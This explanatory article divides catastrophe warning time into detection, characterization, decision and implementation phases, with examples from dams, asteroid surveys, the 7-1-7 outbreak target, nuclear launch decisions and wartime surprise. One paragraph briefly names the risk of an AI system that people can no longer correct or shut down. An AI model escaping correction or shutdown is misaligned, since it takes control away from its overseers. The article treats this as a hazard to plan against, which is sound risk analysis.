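# Catastrophe warning time split into detection, characterization, decision and implementation

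## The four phases of warning time

Warning time is the time between the discovery of a threat and the harm it would do. Planners divide the response into stages because even a long warning can be wasted. A laboratory may take weeks to confirm a disease, ministers may argue over who pays, and engineers need years to build a spacecraft. Asteroid astronomers, health ministries, nuclear planners and computer security teams have each defined their own stages, with different names and starting points, but most of these fit into four phases. Somebody notices the threat (detection), specialists confirm it and estimate its size (characterization), people with authority choose a response (decision), and others carry it out (implementation).

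Suppose a dam stands above a town. At midnight water begins to seep through the foot of the dam. A gauge registers the seepage, but the staff don't read it until six in the morning. An engineer drives out, takes measurements and reports at nine that the dam will probably break at about four in the afternoon and flood the town. The county's emergency manager consults the mayor and the police, and at ten orders an evacuation and approves money for buses. The last household leaves at two. Detection took six hours, characterization three, decision one and implementation four, for a total of fourteen of the sixteen hours between the first seepage and the expected flood.

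### Where each phase begins and ends

Detection starts at *onset*, when someone could first have noticed the threat with the instruments in use, and ends at the first signal that someone recognises as a possible threat. Onset at the dam was midnight because there was a gauge; without one, it would have been when the water showed on the surface.

Characterization starts with that signal and ends when specialists have confirmed the threat and estimated its size, timing and nature well enough for someone to choose a response. For asteroids, the impact probability required depends on the response. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts governments to any object over 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a voluntary body of space agencies that the United Nations endorses, starts planning missions when an object larger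 than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. In the United States, the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) recommends considering a reconnaissance spacecraft at SMPAG's threshold, if there is time to fly one. For a mission to deflect or break up the asteroid, its threshold is a probability above 10%.

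The decision phase begins once there is an adequate assessment and ends when someone has both authorised and funded a response, so a minister's promise without a budget does not end it. The implementation phase runs from authorisation until the response takes effect. It includes building, transport and delivery, which can take a long time. For example, the National Science and Technology Council estimates that even a well-defined reconnaissance spacecraft would need at least three years of construction and launch preparation, and it would then still have to reach the asteroid and collect data.

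The phases don't have to happen in strict order. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study done for the Pentagon at Congress's request, describes officials going back and forth between assessing an attack and weighing options, because a better picture of the attack changes which options make sense. Similarly, the county could have called the bus company at seven, while the engineer was still measuring.

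### Available time and warning time

A *deadline* is the moment after which a given response no longer prevents the harm it should prevent. *Available time* runs from onset to the deadline, and all four phases have to share it. *Warning time*, or lead time, runs from detection to the harm, so it leaves out the delay before anyone noticed. At the dam the available time was sixteen hours and the warning time ten. Where the deadline and the harm coincide, as they do for an evacuation, the relation is a subtraction:

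warning time = available time − detection time

Flood engineers have used a version of this split for decades. *ETL 1110-2-540*, a 1996 technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives the formula T<sub>W</sub> = T<sub>WP</sub> − T<sub>R</sub>, where T<sub>W</sub> is the actual warning time, T<sub>WP</sub> is the maximum potential warning time, and T<sub>R</sub> is the time people take to recognise the flood threat and react to it. According to the letter, forecasters must watch the rain long enough to judge the flood but still leave time for the forecast to be useful. The letter's rule of thumb is to observe for 15 to 25 percent of the watershed's time of concentration, roughly the time water from the farthest edge needs to reach the outlet.

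*Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System* (Carsell, Pingel and Ford, 2004) explains that a warning system can lengthen the time for protective measures by shortening the time people spend collecting data, identifying the flood, notifying others and deciding. If the dam's staff had read the gauge at one in the morning, they would have had fifteen hours of warning instead of ten, but the available time would still have been sixteen hours. If the dam had also had an internal sensor that registered rising water pressure at ten the evening before, two hours ahead of the first seepage, the available time would have been eighteen hours, because onset depends on the instruments in use.

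### Counting from discovery and counting from the first case

Astronomers measure an asteroid's warning time from its discovery to its impact. They can do this because the impact date is fixed and known early. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the exact date of a possible impact is the first fact known, while the probability may take considerable time to refine. The asteroid harms nobody before impact, so the useful figure is the time remaining. This measure excludes any years in which telescopes could have found the asteroid but did not.

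An outbreak has no such end point. Harm begins with the first patient and grows, and nobody knows when it will stop. Investigators therefore count forward from the first case to learn how long the disease spread before anyone responded. Under the 7-1-7 target, health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day, and complete the early response within another 7. The World Health Organization (WHO) has adopted the target as an indicator in its programme of work for 2025–2028. Countries usually notify WHO later, once their own authorities know of the event.

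The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* defines emergence differently for different diseases. For a disease new to an area, it is the day symptoms began in the first patient or in the earliest case that investigators can link to that patient. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a preset threshold. Health workers often do not know this date when they detect the outbreak, and it can change as investigators find earlier cases. A month later, a detection delay first recorded as five days can therefore be revised to twelve.

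One of the toolkit's worked examples is a 2021 infection in the Indian state of Kerala with Nipah, a dangerous virus that fruit bats carry. A 12-year-old boy fell ill on 29 August. A clinician suspected Nipah and sent samples on 3 September, and on 4 September the laboratory found antibodies and health officials learned of the case. They released an action plan on 5 September, and by 6 September they had quarantined contacts and informed the public. The 7-1-7 Alliance scores this as five days to detect, one to notify and two to respond. In the four-phase split, detection took about five days, and characterization, decision and implementation took about one day each. The last three figures are rough, since investigators were still tracing the boy's 240 contacts after the plan came out.

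"Twenty years of warning" for an asteroid is time after detection, while "five days to detect" for a virus is time before it, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which hazard leaves more time.

### What a deadline means for each hazard

Each response to an asteroid impact has its own deadline. People can leave the danger zone up to the last day. Deflection has to come far earlier, because hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed only very slightly, and it generally takes years for that change to shift the asteroid enough to miss Earth.

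For a missile attack, the total warning time is about half an hour, the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States. This deadline applies to launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors detect an enemy launch and before the enemy warheads arrive. Chambers and colleagues write that the president would have "a limited number of minutes" to give the order. Retaliation in general has no such deadline, because submarines on patrol would very probably survive the attack and could fire later.

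In an epidemic, each day of delay adds to the loss, and no single date separates success from failure. Suppose cases double every week and a contact-tracing team can handle 80 patients. If there are 10 patients today, the team has three weeks before the outbreak outgrows it (10 × 2³ = 80). A vaccination campaign might still work after that, though more people would have fallen ill by then. Particular responses therefore have deadlines, but these depend on a growth rate that epidemiologists have to estimate during the outbreak.

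Warning time is hardest to estimate for AI. Some AI incidents resemble an ordinary computer break-in, where the deadline is the moment the intruder does the damage. The larger worry is a system that people can no longer correct or shut down. Researchers dispute whether this will happen at all, and those who expect it differ by decades on when. They also disagree about what the first recognisable sign would be, so the onset is as uncertain as the deadline. One therefore can't work out the available time for AI risk as a whole, but one can for the few responses that have sharp deadlines. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies, so any safeguard that depends on keeping the model in-house has to come before publication.

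### How existing schemes divide the time

Computer security teams rely on two averages, mean time to detect (MTTD) and mean time to respond (MTTR). Cyberhaven's *MTTD and MTTR* (2026), a security vendor's guide, defines the first as the time from the start of an attack until the team identifies it, and the second as the time from detection to full containment. Corelight's *What is MTTR?*, which draws on guidance from the US standards institute NIST, includes triage, analysis, escalation, communication and containment in response. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* comes closer to the four phases because it adds up time to detect, time to identify and time to respond, which gives characterization its own interval. Different companies' MTTR figures may not be comparable, because the abbreviation can also stand for mean time to recover or to repair, as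 TransUnion points out. Both averages also leave out intrusions that a team never finds.

*A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) divides the time after a threat is detected into three intervals. Warning delay runs from when someone detects the threat, or notifies the emergency manager of it, to the first public alert. Warning diffusion runs from the alert to when people receive it, and protective action initiation runs from then until they start to protect themselves. The last interval exists because people rarely act on a first alert. They look for confirmation, ask whether the warning concerns them, and pass it on to others. Each household therefore characterizes the threat and decides what to do while the authorities are already implementing their own decision.

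LifeSim, the US Army Corps of Engineers' software for simulating evacuations, represents these delays as ranges and curves. In examples from the Corps' *Emergency Planning Data*, a manager takes 15 to 30 minutes to verify the hazard and order an evacuation, half the population receives the alert within 40 minutes after it is issued, and half takes protective action within 8 minutes of being alerted. The user enters separate alert curves for day and night. Curves suit the problem better than single figures because implementation ends at a different time for each person, and an evacuation fails for the people who hear or move last.

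| Scheme | Detection | Characterization | Decision | Implementation | What it merges or omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-1-7 target | Emergence to first record (7 days) | Part of early response (7 days) | Part of early response | Part of early response | Merges characterization, decision and implementation; adds a 1-day notification step; counts control measures from their start, not their effect |
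| Nuclear decision phases in Chambers and colleagues | Situation assessment | Situation assessment | Course of action development and evaluation | Direction of the force | Merges detection and characterization; omits the time weapons need to reach their targets |
| Mean time to detect and to respond | Mean time to detect | Mean time to respond | Mean time to respond | Mean time to respond | Merges characterization, decision and implementation |
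| Dam and evacuation delays in Mileti and Sorensen | None | Warning delay | Warning delay | Warning diffusion and protective action initiation | Omits detection and the journey to safety; merges characterization and decision |

Only the nuclear scheme treats decision as a separate phase, and it comes from a study of how presidents would decide rather than from routine measurement. The schemes used to time real events combine decision with other phases. A health ministry that misses the second 7-day target cannot tell from the total whether the laboratory, the minister or the vaccinators caused the delay. The 7-1-7 Alliance asks for a separate date for each of seven early response actions, including laboratory confirmation, so an analyst can recover part of the characterization phase. But none of the seven is an authorisation or a release of funds, so if a minister delayed the response by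 four days, the analyst would have to look for evidence in the written notes on bottlenecks.

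## How to tell which phase limits the response

A health ministry or space agency that has a figure for each phase still has to work out which phase to shorten. The calculation starts from *slack*, the warning time left over once all four phases are complete. If slack is negative, the response comes too late.

slack = available time − (detection + characterization + decision + implementation) + overlap

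*Overlap* is the time during which two phases run at once. The sum in brackets counts that time twice, so the formula adds it back once.

In an invented example, an asteroid first becomes visible to telescopes 10 years before the last date on which a spacecraft could usefully hit it. Astronomers take 4 years to find it and another 1.5 to establish that it is dangerous. Governments take 1 year to agree on a mission and fund it, and engineers need 4 years to build the spacecraft and fly it to the asteroid. That adds up to 10.5 years, so the spacecraft arrives six months late (a slack of −0.5 years).

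Suppose the engineers do the first nine months of building while the astronomers are still measuring, then stop until governments authorise the rest. Overlap is 0.75 years and slack rises to +0.25 years, so the spacecraft arrives three months early. If the engineers also kept building through the year of deliberation, overlap would be 1.75 years and slack +1.25 years. But somebody has to pay for the early work, which may turn out to be unnecessary or unsuited to the asteroid. In practice, overlap requires a small decision to fund early work before the larger decision to authorise the rest.

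### Why the longest phase may not be the one to shorten

When each phase starts only after the previous one ends, saving a day in any phase brings the response forward by a day. The hypothetical spacecraft would arrive on the same date whether astronomers cut detection from 4 years to 3.5 or governments cut deliberation from 1 year to 0.5. The longest phase is therefore not necessarily the *binding phase*, the one whose shortening would do most, for its cost, to make an adequate response arrive in time.

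Cost often breaks the tie. Suppose, again with invented figures, that saving six months would cost $300 million in detection (another survey telescope), $100 million in characterization (more observing time), $500 million in implementation (a second shift and spare parts) and only $10 million in decision. In the decision phase, governments would save the time by agreeing in advance who pays and at what probability they act. Decision is then the best place to spend the money, although it is the shortest phase.

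Spending more money can shorten a phase only up to a point. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a *crash duration*, below which no amount of money can shorten it. They usually had only enough data to draw the cost between the two as a straight line. If the decision phase normally takes 1 year and its crash duration is 0.4 years, governments can save at most 0.6 years there. A planner who needs to save 0.9 years would have to find the other 0.3 in characterization.

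Which phase limits the response also depends on when someone asks. Governments have to buy a telescope before they know of any particular asteroid. Once astronomers have found the asteroid, detection is over and money can only shorten the other three phases. Cochrane describes a similar trade-off in military mobilization, where warning time partly substitutes for readiness. Overestimating the warning time risks defeat, and underestimating it means paying for idle forces.

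### Responses with parallel jobs

Most responses are not a single chain. After authorisation, one team might spend 4 years on the spacecraft while another spends 2.5 years preparing the rocket. Kelley and Walker's method deals with this by drawing each job as an arrow between two events. They included waiting for deliveries, and even for the authorisation of funds, as jobs in their own right. A planner then works forwards through the diagram to find the earliest time E at which each event can happen, and backwards from the completion date to find the latest permissible time L. For a job that runs from event i to event j and has duration y:

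E<sub>j</sub> = the largest value of (E<sub>i</sub> + y) among the jobs that end at j

L<sub>i</sub> = the smallest value of (L<sub>j</sub> − y) among the jobs that start at i

total float = L<sub>j</sub> − E<sub>i</sub> − y

*Ten Best Practices*, a checklist from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that total float is how long a job can slip before it delays the finish. If the completion date is the earliest one possible, the rocket has a float of 4 − 0 − 2.5 = 1.5 years and the spacecraft has none. Jobs without float form the *critical path*. Paying to speed up the rocket would not bring the finish forward, and PMI's *Linear programming* makes the same point about any job off the critical path. Speeding up the spacecraft helps until it takes 2.5 years, after which the planner has to shorten both jobs to finish any sooner.

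Critical-path analysis is therefore good at finding parallel jobs that aren't worth hurrying, but it can't rank phases that follow one another, because they all have the same float.

### The latest decision date

A response's *latest decision date* is its deadline minus its implementation time. In the first example, the deadline is year 10 and implementation takes 4 years, so governments must authorise the mission by year 6. The astronomers finish their assessment at year 5.5, which leaves six months for a decision that takes a year.

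In 1973 Israel missed such a date. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, writes that Israeli planners assumed they would have 48 hours of clear warning before an Egyptian attack, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Senior commanders realised only on 5 October that Egypt was not holding another of its yearly exercises. They ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began, although they had planned to do so at least two days earlier.

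When several responses are possible, each lapses on its own date. The figures below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Response to an asteroid | Must take effect by | Implementation time | Latest decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push, for example by the gravity of a spacecraft flying alongside | 10 years before impact | 5 years | 15 years before impact |
| Collision with a spacecraft | 4 years before impact | 4 years | 8 years before impact |
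| Nuclear explosion | 1 year before impact | 3 years | 4 years before impact |
| Evacuation | Day of impact | 3 months | 3 months before impact |

Governments that decide nine years before impact can choose among three responses. At seven years they have two, and at three years only evacuation. Delay alone can rule out the slow push, even if nobody rejects it.

A slow decision can also leave governments with options that are harder to agree on, which can delay the decision further. In *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) would always prefer a non-nuclear mission that could achieve the same deflection, because a nuclear device could break up international cooperation. Many experts also believe that using one in space would be illegal without authorisation from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

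The spacecraft's flight to the asteroid also uses up warning time. *The Deflector Selector* (Nesvold, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018), a model that matches deflection methods to simulated asteroids, calculates the maximum time a deflection has to work as the time from discovery to impact minus the flight time. It assumes that a spacecraft leaves as soon as astronomers discover the threat. In a real mission, characterization, decision and building would reduce this time further. If astronomers discovered an asteroid ten years before impact, and characterization took 1.5 years, the decision 1, building 3 and the flight 1, the changed orbit would have 3.5 years to carry the asteroid clear of Earth.

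### Launch windows

A spacecraft can leave for an asteroid only when Earth and the asteroid are in suitable positions. In *Planetary Defense Against Asteroid Strikes*, Melamed and Melamed (2018) found three launch opportunities for an invented asteroid from a 2017 planetary defence conference, with impact about ten years after discovery. The table gives the number of Atlas V rockets they calculated for an asteroid 250 metres across. The decision dates allow three years for building and launch preparation, the National Science and Technology Council's minimum for a reconnaissance spacecraft.

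| Window | Launch before impact | Latest decision date | Rockets for dense rock | Rockets for iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3,750 days | 3 years before discovery | 2 | 5 |
| Middle | 2,450 days | About 7 months after discovery | 3 | 7 |
| Late | 1,250 days | About 3 years 10 months after discovery | 5 | 15 |

The early window is lost unless a spacecraft already exists. Melamed and Melamed point out that the United States has no rockets on alert for this purpose and no stock of impactors. To use the middle window, governments would have to authorise construction within seven months of discovery.

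Launch windows also change how much time a saved day gains. If the spacecraft is ready a week after the middle window closes, it has to wait about 1,200 days for the next. Saving a week in any phase before launch would then bring the launch forward by more than three years, while saving a week in flight would still gain only a week. If the spacecraft is ready a month before the window opens, a week saved in deliberation only makes it wait longer on the ground. Bad weather can have the same effect on building work on Earth, which is why GAO suggests in its schedule assessment guide that planners block out November to February for outdoor construction where the ground freezes or rain is intense.

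### Waiting for better data or acting now

Most newly discovered asteroids that might hit Earth turn out to be harmless after more observations. Melamed and Melamed write that early launches are cheapest but most likely to be wasted, while later ones cost more but give astronomers time to check whether the threat is real.

Their figures are enough for a rough comparison. At about $1 billion per launch, deflecting the dense rock costs $3 billion in the middle window and $5 billion in the late one. The remaining assumptions here are invented. An impact would do $1 trillion of damage, a launch in the middle window always works, and by the late window astronomers know for certain whether the asteroid will hit. There is also a 10% chance that the late campaign fails or isn't ready. If p is the probability of impact when the middle window opens, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

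launch in the middle window = 3

wait for the late window = p × (5 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 105p

The two are equal when p is about 2.9%. At 1%, waiting costs $1.05 billion on average, so it is better to wait. At 10%, it costs $10.5 billion on average, so governments should launch.

If there is no late window, waiting costs 1,000p, and the break-even probability falls to 0.3%. Governments that should have waited at a 1% chance of impact should now launch against the same asteroid, because better data would arrive too late to act on.

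Partial measures make this choice less all-or-nothing. For the middle window, Melamed and Melamed suggest researching the asteroid and preparing one rocket and one impactor. This costs money but lets a government decide later whether to launch. They also propose sending a scouting probe in the early window and giving deflection spacecraft a second purpose, such as finding other asteroids, in case the threat disappears after launch.

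Byers and colleagues suggest overlapping the phases in space by flying a scout well ahead of a chain of impactors. They also discuss putting a nuclear device on the scout as a backup. This would avoid a second flight, but other states would probably react as if the decision to use the device had already been made. Governments may have to debate a later decision sooner if overlapping the phases makes it look settled.

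### When nobody knows how long a phase will take

The examples so far assume that every phase has a known length. In the first example, with nine months of early building, slack was +0.25 years. Suppose implementation instead takes either 3.5 or 4.5 years with equal probability, which still averages 4. Slack is then either +0.75 or −0.25 years, so the spacecraft is late half the time even though average slack is positive. A design that always took 4.2 years would be slower on average, but the spacecraft would always arrive eighteen days early. For a catastrophe, the chance of finishing before the deadline matters more than the average finishing date, and sometimes the best way to raise that chance is to make a phase more predictable rather than shorter.

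Averages mislead even more when jobs run in parallel. If the spacecraft and the rocket each take either 3 or 5 years, with equal probability and independently, each takes 4 years on average. But both are ready after 3 years only one time in four. Otherwise the mission waits 5 years, so the average wait is 4.5 years.

According to eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, PERT was introduced in 1957 to support the US Navy's submarine building, and it allows for uncertainty by finding the critical path and then analysing the result in terms of probabilities. GAO recommends simulating a schedule with its risks included, to estimate how likely it is to finish on time. A job can be on the critical path in one simulated run and off it in the next. Kelley and Walker admitted in 1959 that they had no good measure of how critical a job is when durations are uncertain. They thought a definition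 would have to include risk, but did not propose one.

Planners can also underestimate how long tasks will take. According to GAO, they often base durations on the time available instead of the work required, and biased estimates usually favour an earlier finish. In one federal programme for transport workers' identity cards, the schedule put 259 of 302 activities on a seven-day working week without holidays. GAO noted that a 60-day task on such a calendar appears to take two months, but takes about three if people work five days a week. A response plan made this way can show positive slack when there is actually none.

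The deadline may move too. CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites a study of 162 cases in which attackers had set a date. About 44% of the attacks came late, 5% came early and 51% came on schedule. A defender who learned the date and prepared for it would therefore have been ready about 95% of the time, though a late attack can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

These complications explain why people can disagree about which phase of the same timeline limits the response. The first example has several possible answers, even before any overlap is added.

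| Definition of the binding phase | Answer for the invented asteroid | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The longest phase | Detection and implementation, tied at 4 years | Ignores whether anyone could shorten it |
| The phase with the least float | All four, tied | Separates only jobs that run in parallel |
| The phase that overran its plan by most | None, if every phase went to plan | Depends on how generous the plan was |
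| The phase whose shortening would do most, for its cost, to make the response arrive in time | Decision, at $10 million for six months | Requires estimates of costs and probabilities |

Only the last definition can be used to decide where to spend the money. For the asteroid, however, its result depends on assuming that leaders would follow rules they had agreed in advance and that a faster decision would not change the other phases.

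### Can the phases be separated at all?

Kelley and Walker assumed that each job is complete before the next begins, and wrote that one can always define jobs so that this is true. Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, gives reasons to doubt this for warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that analysis and decision are "interactive rather than sequential processes". Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so in his view one can't separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy. In his book *Surprise Attack* (1982), he describes how Stalin had abundant warning of a German invasion in 1941 but held back defensive measures that might look provocative, hoping to avert the attack.

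Whether an assessment is good enough to end characterization depends on who is choosing the response, which is a problem for the four-phase split. American and British intelligence warned their governments of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead. Copple writes that France and Germany were still caught off guard because they refused to believe that Putin was serious. She also describes a planning session at which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

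Even the end of detection can be unclear. At 7:02 a.m., about an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor began, army radar picked up aircraft approaching Oahu. The operators reported them, but the duty officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. The lost hour counts as characterization if detection ended with the radar contact, but as detection if it ended when someone recognised a threat.

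A more serious difficulty is that changing one phase can change another. Suppose analysts shorten characterization by six months but deliver a less certain estimate, and leaders then take eight months longer to decide. The response arrives two months later than before, even though the slack formula gives a gain of six months when the other durations are held fixed. An earlier alarm can also delay the decision. Betts reports that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. After May passed without a war, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers and could no longer argue effectively against them when he was right.

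One reply is that investigators can still date the phases if they agree on rules. Detection might end with the first written report that names the threat, characterization with the first official estimate above a set threshold, and decision with the signature that releases the money. Ikani (2025) used dated records to do something close to this in *Beyond the Binary*. From 23 public records, she traced which warnings officials issued, when and to whom, before the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and Russia's annexation of Crimea. She assessed the quality of the analysis, the communication of the warning and the response of decision-makers separately, and found that performance often differed considerably among the three. Failures of intelligence and of policy can therefore be separated in at least some respects.

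But dates fixed by convention establish only when things happened, not why a phase took as long as it did or whether leaders would have acted earlier on an earlier report. Written records can also miss a warning that someone gave aloud or decided not to pass on. Some successful warnings are hard to recognise. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker may call off an attack once surprise is lost, which makes the warning look wrong.

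The conventions work best where people agree on a threshold before the emergency. SMPAG has a published 1% threshold for planning asteroid missions, so investigators can tell when an asteroid crossed it without knowing what any minister believed. Intelligence agencies have no comparable measure of an enemy's intentions, so after a surprise attack, investigators must rely partly on their judgement of what leaders believed to determine when characterization ended and decision began.

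## Simulations and design studies of detection and response times

Investigators can date the phases of an emergency only after it has happened. No space agency has yet had to stop an asteroid, so estimates for that hazard come from simulated telescope surveys and engineers' schedules. Researchers who plan for new viruses also depend on models. Most of these studies examine one phase closely and skip the rest. They also measure time between different start and end points, so one can't simply add up their figures.

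### Warning times from the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is to photograph the sky repeatedly for ten years. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) simulated which asteroids it would find before they hit Earth, and how far in advance.

Collisions are so rare that a random sample of simulated asteroids contains almost none. An earlier team had to draw about 180 million objects to get 3,000 impactors. Cheng and colleagues instead took model asteroids whose paths cross Earth's orbit and changed their timing, keeping the shape and tilt of each orbit the same. For example, if an asteroid reached the crossing point in March and Earth got there in June, they would delay the asteroid by three months. About one in eight of the resulting objects was usable, which gave them 17,424 impactors with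 impact dates spread evenly over the ten years of the survey.

A program called Sorcha then checked whether each asteroid would be in the frame and bright enough to detect in each of the observatory's planned exposures. To count as a discovery, an asteroid has to be detected at least twice a night on at least three nights within 15 days, so that Rubin's software can link the detections. Warning time is the time from that link to the impact.

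| Diameter | Simulated impactors | Found at all | With a recorded warning time | Median warning among those | More than a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 5.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 14.0% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 32.7% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 64.4% | 1,218 days | 39.0% |

The fourth column is not in the paper but is the sum of its bands of warning time (under a day, one to seven days and so on). This sum would be expected to equal the share found, but it falls well short in every class. Adding the bands reproduces the total in the paper's text, 5.76% of all impactors found at least a week before impact, only if the bands are separate. According to a note under the paper's table, however, they are cumulative, in which case they should not be added.

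Cheng and colleagues do not explain the gap. A likely reason is that the software linked the missing asteroids only after their impact date. This can happen in the simulation because the objects come within 0.04 astronomical units of Earth (about 6 million kilometres) but do not necessarily hit it, and then continue past. This explanation would also fit the paper's statement that Rubin identifies fewer than 6% of objects under 20 metres before impact. If so, the fourth column is the relevant one for warning.

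The medians can also mislead because they exclude asteroids with no recorded warning. Of the 59 large impactors, 21 had none. Counting their warning time as zero lowers the median for large impactors from more than three years to somewhere between one and six months. For asteroids of 50–140 metres, the median drops to zero, since two thirds of them had no warning.

The share of asteroids that Rubin would find too late depends on how long the response takes. If an evacuation needs a week, Rubin alone would be too late for 96% of the smallest class, 88% of the next, 69% of those between 50 and 140 metres, and 37% of the largest. If a response needs a year, it would be too late for 61% of the largest class. The percentages for the largest class are based on only 59 objects, so each asteroid changes them by 1.7 points.

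Nearly every simulated impactor passed through Rubin's field of view at some point. The small ones were mostly too faint, but about 83% of the missed asteroids over 140 metres, and 74% of those between 50 and 140 metres, were detected, but on too few nights. More frequent visits would help with these, while a bigger mirror would not fix most of the failures among the large asteroids. Cheng and colleagues also simulated a survey modelled on the planned Argus Array, which would see less far but return to the same patch of sky within a minute or so. It found 61% of the large asteroids and 10% of the 50–140 metre class, with nearly half of its discoveries in the last week before impact.

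The simulation understates warning time in two ways. It leaves out other telescopes and the existing catalogue of asteroids. It also starts with an empty record, so an asteroid that strikes in the second year can't have had more than two years of warning. When the team left out impacts before May 2027, the median for large asteroids rose by 233 days. However, the simulation does not calculate impact probabilities, and astronomers would have to spend part of the warning time establishing that the asteroid was going to hit.

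### Blind time

Farnocchia, Bernardi and Valsecchi (2012), in *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning*, asked how long a survey has to run before it gives useful warning at least half the time. They simulated a network of telescopes that scans the whole visible sky every night but detects only objects at least about ten times brighter than the faintest Rubin can see. The simulation covered 100 years and 4,950 hypothetical impactors.

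First they needed a definition of useful warning. They set a minimum lead time, counted from the first calculated orbit to the impact, that shrinks with the size of the asteroid:

required lead time in days = 30 × e<sup>−0.5(H − 22)</sup>

H is the absolute magnitude, a measure of how bright the asteroid would look at a standard distance. Larger asteroids have lower values. The diameters below are approximate, because a dark asteroid can be as faint as a smaller pale one.

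| H | Diameter | Required lead time | Never found | Found only on the final approach | Found on an earlier pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 160 m | 30 days | 4.2% | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| 24 | 65 m | 11 days | 15.0% | 18.5% | 66.5% |
| 26 | 25 m | 4 days | 31.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| 28 | 10 m | 1.5 days | 52.1% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

*Blind time* is the time from the start of the survey until half of the impactors of a given brightness have at least the required lead time. It was about ten years for an asteroid like the one that flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, about twenty years for slightly smaller asteroids (H = 25), and about sixty years for 10-metre objects.

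The survey gives some warnings even during its blind time. In its first decade, a Tunguska-sized impactor had about a 45% chance of being detected more than a week before impact. This chance rises as the survey continues, because an asteroid usually passes near Earth several times before it hits. Detection on an earlier pass may give decades of warning, while first detection on the final approach gives days or weeks. Few asteroids have warning times between these ranges, so the average warning time is not typical.

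Farnocchia and colleagues point out that the required lead time allows only for refining the orbit and evacuating people. A deflection needs years of lead time. A survey that has run long enough to support evacuations may therefore still be too new to support deflections, which would have a separate, longer blind time.

### Asteroids from the Sun's direction and long-period comets

About a fifth of Farnocchia's impactors came from within 40 degrees of the Sun, where the simulated telescopes could not look. Astronomers can find such an asteroid well before impact only if they see it on an earlier pass. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,600 people, approached from within 15 degrees of the Sun. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope* that conventional survey telescopes could not have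 detected it there.

Kim and colleagues also calculate the longest warning that a single approach can give by dividing the greatest distance at which a telescope can see the asteroid by the asteroid's speed relative to Earth. Their proposed telescope could in theory see a 50-metre asteroid at 1.24 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. The asteroid would cover that distance in 107 days at 20 kilometres a second, or 72 days at 30 kilometres a second. For a 20-metre asteroid, the limits are 58 and 39 days. These figures assume perfect lighting, continuous coverage and immediate processing. The telescope would give no warning of an asteroid that stays hidden in the Sun's glare.

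Long-period comets can be several kilometres across and easy to see, but their previous pass may have been thousands of years ago, so no survey can have a record of it, and running a survey for longer does not end the blind time. *Don't Forget to Look Up* (Lubin and Cohen, 2022) uses Comet NEOWISE, which is about 5 kilometres wide, as its example. An infrared space telescope found the comet on 27 March 2020, and it missed Earth by a wide margin at its closest approach on 23 July, less than four months later. Neither asteroid simulation includes such comets, because both drew their impactors from models of near-Earth objects, which return every few years.

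### How many people fall ill before sequencing finds a new virus

A virus keeps spreading while laboratories look for it, so researchers often measure the delay in infections as well as days. Metagenomic sequencing can find an unfamiliar virus because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one named disease. Sewage is a convenient sample because it covers a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. But the new virus makes up a tiny part of the sample, so the laboratory may have to read a great many fragments to find enough that come from the virus.

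A model of detection by wastewater sequencing has to link the share of people infected to the share of sequenced fragments that come from the virus. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this link by combining sequencing data from four wastewater studies with independent estimates of how common 11 human viruses were at the time. They then calculated what it would cost to detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 before it had infected 0.01% of the population, or 100 people in a city of a million.

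They found that an enrichment panel, a set of molecular baits that concentrates chosen viruses in the sample, cut the yearly cost by a factor of 24 to 29. But the baits can make the system less sensitive to an unexpected virus that isn't on the panel. The results also varied widely between wastewater studies, even after the team adjusted for how many people were infected. They suspect this is because sewers and laboratory methods differ. A city that wanted to rely on the 0.01% figure would have to measure its own system first.

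Infections also grow between taking a sample and getting the result. Suppose infections double every week and the laboratory needs ten days. If a sample contains enough virus to detect when 100 people have been infected, about 270 will have been infected by the time the result is read (100 × 2<sup>10/7</sup>). Sequencing more fragments would allow detection at fewer than 100 infections, and a faster laboratory would reduce the number of new infections during the wait.

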